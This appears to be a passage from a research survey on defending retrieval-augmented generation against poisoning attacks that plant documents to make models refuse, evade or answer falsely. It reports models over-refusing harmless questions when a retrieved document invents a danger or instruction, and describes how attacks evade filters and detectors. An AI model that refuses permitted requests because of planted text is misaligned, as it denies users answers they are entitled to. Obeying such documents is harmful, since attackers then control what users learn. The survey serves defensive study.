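An operator can have a language model reword each question before retrieval so that it may no longer match the planted document. The next table shows the results for four attacks. The DEJA figures are soft-failure rates, apparently for Llama-2-7B, and the rest are attack success rates.

| Attack, target model and dataset | Original question | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming, six open models, NQ | 32–72% | 2–16% |
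| MutedRAG, GPT-3.5 Turbo, HotpotQA | 94.7% | 97.1% |
| TabooRAG, GPT-5.2, NQ | 76.3% | 74.1% |
| TabooRAG, GPT-5.2, MS-MARCO | 68.5% | 43.8% |
| TabooRAG, GPT-5.2, HotpotQA | 94.5% | 95.4% |
| DEJA, NQ | 96.7% | 91.3% |
| DEJA, FiQA | 97.8% | 94.5% |
| DEJA, HotpotQA | 85.1% | 83.9% |

Rewording the question works against jamming mainly because the planted text loses most of its effect on the model, even when the retriever still returns it. With Llama-2-7B and documents aimed at a "too little information" reply, the retriever returned the blocking document for 68% of rewordings, but the attack blocked only 10%. The attack therefore succeeded in about 15% of the cases where the document was retrieved (10/68), compared with about 60% for the original questions. The search had tuned the document's tokens to one exact prompt, so even a small change could make them ineffective.

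The text planted by the other three attacks still applies when the user rewords the question. MutedRAG's instruction to change the subject applies to any phrasing, and TabooRAG's invented danger and DEJA's invented dispute concern the subject itself. If the document still reaches the model, it has much the same effect as before. The exception is TabooRAG on MS-MARCO, which retrieval may explain. Even with the original wording, the planted document reached the top five for only 70.6% of questions, and Li and colleagues don't report the figure after rewording.

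On HotpotQA, DEJA's soft failures fell by about one percentage point, but hard failures rose from 11.5% to 13.8%, so the total share of poor answers rose slightly.

Rewording also changes results when there is no attack. In Shafran and colleagues' tests, 5–14% of rewordings lost an answer that the original question had received, and 6–10% gained one. In one case, GPT-4-Turbo translated a question about why people celebrate Holi into Hindi, and Llama-2-7B then explained Passover. The extra model call adds cost and delay. An attacker could respond by tuning each document against several phrasings, although the search would then require more computation.

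Shafran and colleagues also reworded the blocking documents themselves. This cut jamming to under 10% in every case because it replaced the stray tokens with natural text. To use this defence, an operator would have to reword the whole knowledge base, and many applications can't accept altered sources. It would probably do little against TabooRAG or DEJA, since a faithful rewording would keep the false claims.

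### Retrieving more documents

Retrieving more documents gives the model more genuine evidence to weigh against the planted text, which helps somewhat against jamming. When Shafran and colleagues raised the number of retrieved documents from 5 to 10, the attack success rate on NQ fell from 66% to 51% for Llama-2-7B and from 39% to 26% for Vicuna-7B. The longer prompts sometimes exceeded these models' context windows.

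The other attacks' success rates stayed level or rose as *k* increased. For DEJA on NQ, raising *k* from 4 to 10 increased soft failures from 96.7% to 98.9% on Llama-2-7B and from 85.6% to 92.2% on Mistral 7B. TabooRAG's ASR on NQ also generally rose as *k* went from 1 to 10, as did MutedRAG's on HotpotQA at larger values of *k*.

The results conflict because a larger *k* can dilute the planted text but also gives a lower-ranked blocking document another chance of entering the prompt. Suppose a blocking document reaches the model for 80% of questions at *k* = 5 and blocks 90% of those, for an ASR of 72%. If at a larger *k* it reaches the model for 95% of questions but, because of dilution, blocks only 85% of those, the ASR rises to about 81%.

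Jamming documents already reached the top five more than 97% of the time, so retrieving more documents could only dilute them. TabooRAG's recall on NQ was 82.4% at *k* = 5, so a larger *k* could retrieve its blocking documents more often, and genuine evidence did little to weaken their effect on GPT-5.2.

Recall can't explain much of DEJA's increase, because its documents already reached the top five for at least 94% of questions. More sources may give the model more apparent disagreements to report. The increase may also be partly chance, since Mistral's percentages are consistent with a difference of six questions out of 90. Suo and colleagues argue that MutedRAG's text draws the model's attention even in a longer prompt, but a larger *k* may also have brought in documents planted for similar questions.

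### Newer detectors and refusal attacks

Many newer detectors target false answers, and researchers often don't test them on refusals. *GuardRAG* (2026), a filter for retrieved documents, counts an attack as successful only if the reply contains the attacker's chosen wrong answer. A system that refused every question would therefore have an attack success rate of zero. The study also reports accuracy, which refusals would lower, and the share of genuine documents removed.

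*Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems* (Levi, 2026) presents a detection method that uses Llama 3.1 8B to summarise the retrieved documents. It then compares the summary's embedding and the model's uncertainty and internal activations with those from up to ten sets of genuine documents. A result far outside the usual range suggests tampering, and the operator doesn't need to know which question the attacker has targeted. Levi mentions refusal attacks as a threat but tested the method only on PoisonedRAG, which aims to produce false answers.

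This detector missed 486 of 2,496 poisoned sets, or 19.5%. Each set of five documents included one to three planted ones. A blocking attack usually plants just one, but Levi doesn't report results for single-plant sets separately. If they made up a third of the poisoned sets and accounted for all the misses, the detector would have missed 58% of them. However, a blocking document might make the model refuse to write the summary at all, which would be easy to notice. The study had too few unpoisoned sets to measure false alarms properly.

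RAGuard is a partial exception, because Cheng and colleagues included jamming among the four main attacks they tested it against. They report that the detector is highly effective overall. It retrieves more than *k* documents, filters them, and passes at most *k* of the rest to the model. The filter uses the two perplexity tests and also rejects documents suspiciously similar to the question, which should catch attackers who copy the question into their documents.

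Cheng and colleagues describe setting the similarity test's threshold from a random sample of the knowledge base. But almost any retrieved document is closer to the question than nearly all random documents are, so the rule, read strictly, would reject most genuine results. It would be more sensible to set the threshold using genuine documents that the retriever returned for other questions.

Their mathematical guarantee doesn't hold for refusal attacks either. It assumes the model answers correctly whenever more than half of the documents it reads are genuine. TabooRAG breaks that assumption by blocking answers with one document out of five.

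Attackers can also avoid the similarity test. CamoDocs, an attack designed by Jung and colleagues, plants false answers without copying the question. It mixes harmful and harmless passages and replaces some words to spread out the documents' vectors. Its average success rate was 61.8% on GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Filters that group documents by similarity and delete suspicious ones, such as TrustRAG, reduced its success, but they also made the systems much less useful on questions that depend on retrieval. CamoDocs hasn't been shown to cause refusals, but its method of disguise doesn't depend on the answer being false.

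### Why rare attacks make filters expensive

Tests of detectors usually contain far more blocking documents than a real collection would. Suppose one of every 100,000 uploads is a blocking document, and a filter catches 90% of blocking documents but wrongly flags 1% of genuine ones. For every 100,000 uploads, an operator who discards everything the filter flags will remove about 1,000 genuine documents and, on average, 0.9 blocking documents.

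More generally, let π be the share of uploads that are blocking documents, *r* the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* the share of genuine documents that it wrongly flags. The share of flagged documents that really are blocking documents is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.00001 \times 0.9}{0.00001 \times 0.9 + 0.99999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.09\%$$

Even catching every attack would barely change this figure, because most flagged documents are false alarms. For half of the flagged documents to be real attacks, the filter could wrongly flag only about nine genuine documents in a million. Li and colleagues' plausibility and fake-news checks use thresholds that reject about 5% of genuine passages, so they would discard about 5,000 genuine documents per 100,000 uploads.

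Combining filters to catch more kinds of attack increases the loss of genuine documents. If three filters each wrongly flag 5% of genuine documents independently, and the operator discards any document that at least one of them flags, the loss rises to about 14%.

The operator could hold flagged documents for a person to check instead of deleting them. At two minutes each, 1,000 documents would take about 33 hours to check, and the reviewer would seldom see a real attack. This might be worthwhile for a small collection with few contributors, but it would be hard to sustain for one that constantly adds web pages. If attacks were more common, fewer of the flagged documents would be genuine. With one blocking document per 1,000 uploads, the same filter would flag about 11 genuine documents for each blocking document it caught.

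### Collections that discuss danger

A filter that looks for alarming content will wrongly reject more documents about overdoses, violent crimes or computer attacks than about television shows. Medical, legal and security collections contain many such documents, and their users often need them.

A filter can have a low overall false-alarm rate but still wrongly remove many documents of one type. Suppose that 2% of a medical collection of 100,000 documents consists of safety notices, and that a filter wrongly flags 30% of these but only 0.4% of everything else. Its overall false-alarm rate is about 1%, but it would remove 600 of the 2,000 safety notices. An operator should therefore measure false alarms separately for each type of document.

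Deciding which documents to remove is especially difficult with TabooRAG because its documents imitate real warnings. An invented investigation into contaminated tea includes dates, official bodies and reports of people in hospital, just as a genuine product recall does. A fake privacy order can closely resemble a real court order that protects a witness. In security collections, an injection classifier may also flag a legitimate report on prompt injection because it quotes the instructions the classifier is meant to detect.

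Checking a document's source could distinguish some genuine warnings from fake ones, for example by confirming a recall with the agency that supposedly issued it. The filters tested against TabooRAG judged only the text. If such a filter removes a genuine recall notice, the system may recommend the recalled product, and the user would have no sign that a warning was missing.

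## Building systems that keep answering when one document is bad

Any filter lenient enough to keep genuine warnings will also let some blocking documents through. An operator can prepare for them by building a system that one bad document can't stop from answering. Most research on such systems deals with planted false answers, so its results apply only partly to refusals.

### Answering from each document separately

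Ordinary RAG puts all the retrieved documents in one prompt. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed isolating the documents instead. Their defence, RobustRAG, has a keyword version with four steps:

1. The model answers the question once per document, seeing only that document each time.
2. The system discards every reply that contains "I don't know" and extracts keywords from the rest, counting each keyword no more than once per reply.
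3. It keeps the keywords whose count is at least $\mu = \min(\alpha n, \beta)$. Here *n* is the number of replies left after step 2, and α and β are settings.
4. The model answers the question again from these keywords alone, without the documents.

A planted document can add at most one to any keyword's count, but the settings have to suit the number of documents retrieved. Xiang and colleagues retrieved ten and used α = 0.2 and β = 3 for short answers. With five documents, the same settings would never give a threshold above 1, so the defence would keep every keyword.

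This example uses the question of where *The Great Outdoors* is set, with *k* = 5 and α raised to 0.4. If a blocking document makes the model reply that answering would be harmful, RobustRAG counts that reply as an answer, with keywords such as "harmful", because it doesn't contain "I don't know". The table compares RobustRAG's rule with a modified one that also discards safety refusals.

| Replies from the five documents | RobustRAG's rule | Refusals also discarded |
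|---|---|---|
| 3 "Bass Lake", 1 "I don't know", 1 refusal | Threshold 1.6, keeps "Bass Lake" | Threshold 1.2, keeps "Bass Lake" |
| 2 "Bass Lake", 3 refusals | Threshold 2, keeps "Bass Lake" and "harmful" | Threshold 0.8, keeps "Bass Lake" |
| 1 "Bass Lake", 1 "I don't know", 3 refusals | Threshold 1.6, keeps only "harmful" | Threshold 0.4, keeps "Bass Lake" |

One blocking document fails under either rule. Three can suppress the genuine answers under RobustRAG's rule, but not under the modified one, because a refusal offers no competing answer. The modified rule can still return a false answer. In the last row, the answer rests on a single document, which could be false. An attacker who can plant three documents could also put the same false answer in all of them, making it the most common one. Nobody appears to have tested the modified rule.

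For some questions, RobustRAG comes with a mathematical guarantee. It is easiest to see with multiple-choice questions, where each document's reply is a vote. If an attacker gets *m* documents into the top-k, *k* − *m* genuine ones remain. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be the votes that these give to the most popular answer and the runner-up. The attacker can't change the result if

$$v_1 - v_2 > m$$

With *k* = 5 and one planted document, a 3–1 split among the four genuine documents is safe because the lead is 2. With three planted documents, only two genuine ones remain, so the lead can't exceed 2 and there is no guarantee.

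For free-text answers, Xiang and colleagues work out every set of keywords that an attacker could cause to survive, and check that the model answers correctly from each. With ten documents, one of them planted, Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B were guaranteed to correctly answer 69–71% of multiple-choice questions but only 26–36% of questions from Natural Questions (NQ). The guarantee holds whatever the planted text contains, so no single blocking document could suppress those answers. The researchers tested attacks that used false answers and prompt injection, not refusals.

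The guarantee also holds only if useful genuine documents outnumber planted ones. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 70% of retrieved documents don't directly contain the answer. If each of four genuine documents independently had a 30% chance of containing it, at least two would do so only about 35% of the time. Real documents aren't independent, and the odds would be better for a well-covered subject.

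A second version of RobustRAG has the model predict each token from every document separately, then adds up the probabilities. If the model gives "Bass" a probability of 0.8 with each of four genuine documents, the total is 3.2, while one blocking document can add at most 1 to the first word of a refusal. With three blocking documents and two genuine ones, the refusal could win by 3 to 1.6. This version needs the model's token probabilities, which a commercial model may not provide.

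### Questions that need several documents

Suppose a user asks which of two film directors is older, and each director's birth year is in a different document. A model given one document at a time can't answer from either, so it outputs "I don't know" twice and RobustRAG discards both replies.

The loss is clear on HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy with no attack, using ten retrieved documents and 100 questions per dataset. Each cell gives the accuracy of ordinary RAG, then of RobustRAG.

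| Model | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 71% → 64% | 73% → 57% | 82% → 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78% → 67% | 76% → 55% | 86% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69% → 63% | 71% → 55% | 77% → 76% |

With 100 questions, differences of a few points mean little, but all three models lost 16 to 21 points on HotpotQA. Zhou and colleagues found a larger loss for Mistral Nemo 12B, which fell from 78% to 54%. The same model scored 57% with no documents, so the defence removed the benefit of retrieval on these questions.

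Putting documents into small groups helps a little. On RealtimeQA, a dataset of questions about current news, groups of three removed a seven-point loss for Mistral 7B. But larger groups mean fewer votes, and a blocking document spoils its whole group. Small groups also rarely bring the right documents together. If a system splits five documents into groups of two, two and one, a given pair shares a group only 20% of the time.

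Xiang and colleagues leave such questions to future work and suggest splitting each into simpler ones. For the two directors, the system would look up each birth year with RobustRAG and then compare them. With five documents per lookup, this takes 14 model calls (12 for the lookups, one to split the question and one to combine the results), compared with one for ordinary RAG.

### Choosing documents that agree

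Later defences use the separate answers only to select documents, which the model then reads together. In *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), a small classifier checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, preferring higher-ranked documents in a tie. With GPT-4o mini on NQ, the system scored 66.0% without an attack, compared with 66.6% for ordinary RAG and 60.4% for RobustRAG. When the top-ranked document contained a planted instruction, it scored 59.6%, compared with 31.2% for ordinary RAG.

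If the classifier makes no mistakes, the method removes all planted documents as long as they make up less than half of the total. With an imperfect classifier, the proof allows for at most a fifth and applies only when *k* is large. One planted document out of five is within the limit for a perfect classifier, but three that agreed with each other would form the largest group.

A refusal could undermine this method even when only one document is bad. Shen and colleagues assume that an attacker wants a particular answer, which will contradict the genuine ones. "I can't help with that" contains no claim about where a film is set, so the classifier may find no contradiction. The blocking document would then stay in the selected set and go into the final prompt, where it could cause another refusal. Shen and colleagues also remove documents that lead to "I don't know", which would catch refusals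 in those words. But the same step removes a document that holds only half of the answer, so questions about two directors would remain a problem.

RAGSentinel, the defence by Quan and colleagues, measures how each document changes the internal state of a second, smaller model, and drops documents whose effect differs from that of the majority. It doesn't need to generate separate answers, and took 0.99 seconds per NQ question, compared with 0.49 for ordinary RAG and 3.15 for RobustRAG. It keeps at most half of the documents, rounded up, so at *k* = 5 it discards at least two. The tests covered only attacks that cause false answers, not refusals. *PRA-RAG* (2026) also offers a provable defence, and criticises RobustRAG for how much computation it needs and how hard its outputs are to combine.

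An operator may gain as much by adding genuine documents. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) added more texts containing the right answers to several datasets. On NQ, the success rates of the three attacks by Shafran and colleagues fell from 85% to 3% for direct instructions, from 87% to 5% for model-written text and from 59% to 1% for the trial-and-error search. The retrieval score for the planted texts also fell sharply, so the new documents mostly kept those texts out of the top-k. Adding answers did little against TabooRAG, the attack that invents a danger, probably because the blocking document stayed in the prompt in that test.

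### Retrying after a refusal

Isolation makes every question more expensive, whether or not anyone is attacking. A system could instead answer normally and take extra steps only after a refusal:

1. A model judges the user's question alone, without the documents. If the request is harmful, the refusal stands.
2. If the request is harmless, the system removes one document and tries again.
3. If it gets another refusal, it puts that document back and removes the next one.

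If one of five retrieved documents is blocking the answer, leaving out a different document on each retry will exclude it within five retries, or three on average if the order is random. Judging the question takes one more call, for up to six extra calls. If a model also has to decide whether each reply is a refusal, the maximum rises to 12, and the check on the first reply runs for every question.

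If three of the five documents are blocking documents, all five of these retries fail. The system would then have to try every way of removing two documents and then three, for up to 5 + 10 + 10 = 25 retries. Retrying with each document alone takes only five, and succeeds if at least one genuine document contains the whole answer.

If 2% of questions led to a refusal and each refusal needed six extra calls, retrying would add an average of 0.12 calls per question. At *k* = 5, keyword isolation adds five short calls to every question. Attackers could force more retries, however, by planting blocking documents for popular questions. Retrying also does nothing against DEJA, the attack that invents a dispute, because a fluent but evasive answer doesn't look like a refusal.

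Nobody appears to have tested this procedure against blocking documents. In the closest experiment, Li and colleagues added a check on refusals to their tests of TabooRAG. Whenever the system refused, they gave GPT-5.2 the question, all the retrieved documents and the reply, and used it to judge whether the documents supported the refusal.

| Dataset | Attack success without check | With check |
|---|---|---|
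| NQ | 76.3% | 75.9% |
| MS-MARCO | 68.5% | 66.0% |
| HotpotQA | 94.5% | 93.8% |

The largest drop is about four questions. Even that overstates the benefit to users, because Li and colleagues counted an attack as failed once the verifier rejected the refusal, and rejecting a refusal doesn't produce an answer.

The verifier failed because it read the same document as the model it was checking. If a document says that naming a songwriter puts that person in danger, the retrieved text supports a refusal, and a second model that trusts the document will agree with the first. A verifier that saw only the question would have no such reason to refuse, because whether someone may ask who wrote a pop song doesn't depend on what an attacker has added to the knowledge base.

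Retrying with a different prompt uses fewer resources than other kinds of retry, but it works only against fragile attacks. When Li and colleagues switched to another general-purpose prompt template on NQ, the success rate of Shafran and colleagues' search fell from 63.7% to 14.3% on Llama 3 8B and from 21.5% to 9.3% on GPT-5.2. TabooRAG's rate barely changed, going from 61.6% to 60.5% on Llama 3 8B and from 76.3% to 77.8% on GPT-5.2.

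A system can also fall back on what the model learned in training. TrustRAG has the model write down relevant information from its training, compare this with the retrieved documents and choose the more reliable source. On HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 8B answered 38% of questions correctly from memory, against 71% with ordinary RAG. This fallback doesn't help when the answer isn't in the training data, as with a company's customer complaints or last week's court ruling.

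### Training models to read documents differently

Developers can train a model to rank instructions by their source. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to put the operator's instructions above the user's, and both above instructions in third-party text. This could help against MutedRAG and WDoS, the false safety warning, since both attacks depend on planted instructions. The paper tested instructions planted in web content, but not documents meant to block answers to harmless questions.

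This kind of training may partly explain why newer models resist MutedRAG better, but WDoS still works on them, and no study has compared the same model with and without the training. Ranking instructions should help even less against TabooRAG, because its documents contain no instructions. The model instead has to judge whether a claim is true and relevant.

Training against over-refusal deals with that judgement more directly. *FalseReject* (2025), by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, provides about 16,000 harmless questions that sound dangerous, with answers that include reasoning about the context before the final response. Training on them made models refuse fewer harmless questions. As in XSTest, however, the alarming words are in the question, so the results don't show whether the training would also reduce refusals when those words are in a retrieved document.

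Training for RAG would need examples in which the question is harmless, the retrieved documents include a planted warning, and the target output is a useful answer. It would also need examples in which the warning is genuine and the model should heed it, because otherwise the model could learn to ignore every warning.

Models already often misjudge whether evidence justifies an answer. *RefusalBench*, which Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues presented at the EACL conference in 2026, alters documents so that they become ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, and tests whether a model correctly abstains, which the paper calls refusing. Across more than 30 models, accuracy on these cases fell below 50% when there were several documents. Some models answered too readily, and others abstained too readily. Larger models and longer reasoning did not solve the problem, though the researchers found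 that training can improve this skill. Training a model only to refuse less could therefore replace blocked answers with confident answers based on bad evidence.

### Steering the model away from refusal

An operator who runs an open-weight model can change its activations without retraining it. Maskey and colleagues, who built the RagRefuse dataset, compared two sets of prompts. Set *A* had harmless questions with harmless documents, which the model answered. Set *O* had harmless questions with some harmful documents, which it refused. For each prompt *x*, they scaled the activations at one layer to length 1 and averaged them over all tokens to get *h*(*x*). The steering vector is the difference between the two sets' averages:

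$$v = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) - \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{x \in O} h(x)$$

While the model writes its reply, the system changes the activation $h_t$ at every generated token to

$$\tilde h_t = h_t + \alpha v$$

where α sets the strength. On harmless questions, over-refusal fell from 53.4% to 4.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 4.7% to zero for Qwen1.5 7B.

Maskey and colleagues used part of the test set to choose the combination of layer and strength that gave the most direct answers. None of their percentages corresponds to a whole number of the 263 harmless test questions, so they may have left this part out of the final count. Even if they did, the tuning questions came from the same narrow source as the rest, so the fall may not be as large on other collections.

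The bigger gap is that Maskey and colleagues say steering preserves legitimate refusals but report no refusal rate for harmful questions after steering. They collected a third set of prompts with harmful questions, but the formula doesn't use it. They also chose the settings that produced the most answers, which gave them no reason to protect justified refusals.

The two sets differ in both their documents and the model's response, so the vector may partly represent "these documents are harmless" as well as "answer the question". Comparing answered and refused prompts with equally harmful documents would separate the two meanings. Maskey and colleagues also warn that the method may fail on prompts designed by an attacker, and they didn't test it on blocking documents.

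### The cost of discounting danger

Like document filters, these designs can lose a genuine warning. A majority rule could discard a recall notice because the other four documents describe the product as safe, and a retry could remove the notice to get an answer. A system that drops a document to get an answer could at least tell the user and link to the document.

The request itself may also be harmful. An and colleagues found that retrieved documents can already make models answer harmful questions they would otherwise refuse. This could get worse if a system steers every reply away from refusal or retries with different combinations of documents until the model answers.

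Judging the user's request separately avoids much of this conflict. A filter that checks only the question can reject a request for help making a bomb even when the retrieved documents are harmless, and can allow a question about a film even when a document is alarming. The retry procedure makes the same check before it removes any documents. Isolation doesn't include this check, so an operator would have to add it.

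A request such as "Summarise this file" can look harmless until the system reads the file, which could contain a recipe or instructions for making a weapon. A second check on the finished answer can catch the weapon instructions, provided it reads the answer and not the retrieved text. Neither check would enforce a real court order that forbids naming a witness, because a name looks harmless on its own. For such cases, the operator could keep a list of restrictions that outsiders can't edit and let only that list block an answer. A forged court order in the knowledge base then couldn't block an answer, but a genuine one would also have no effect if the operator had failed to add it to the list.
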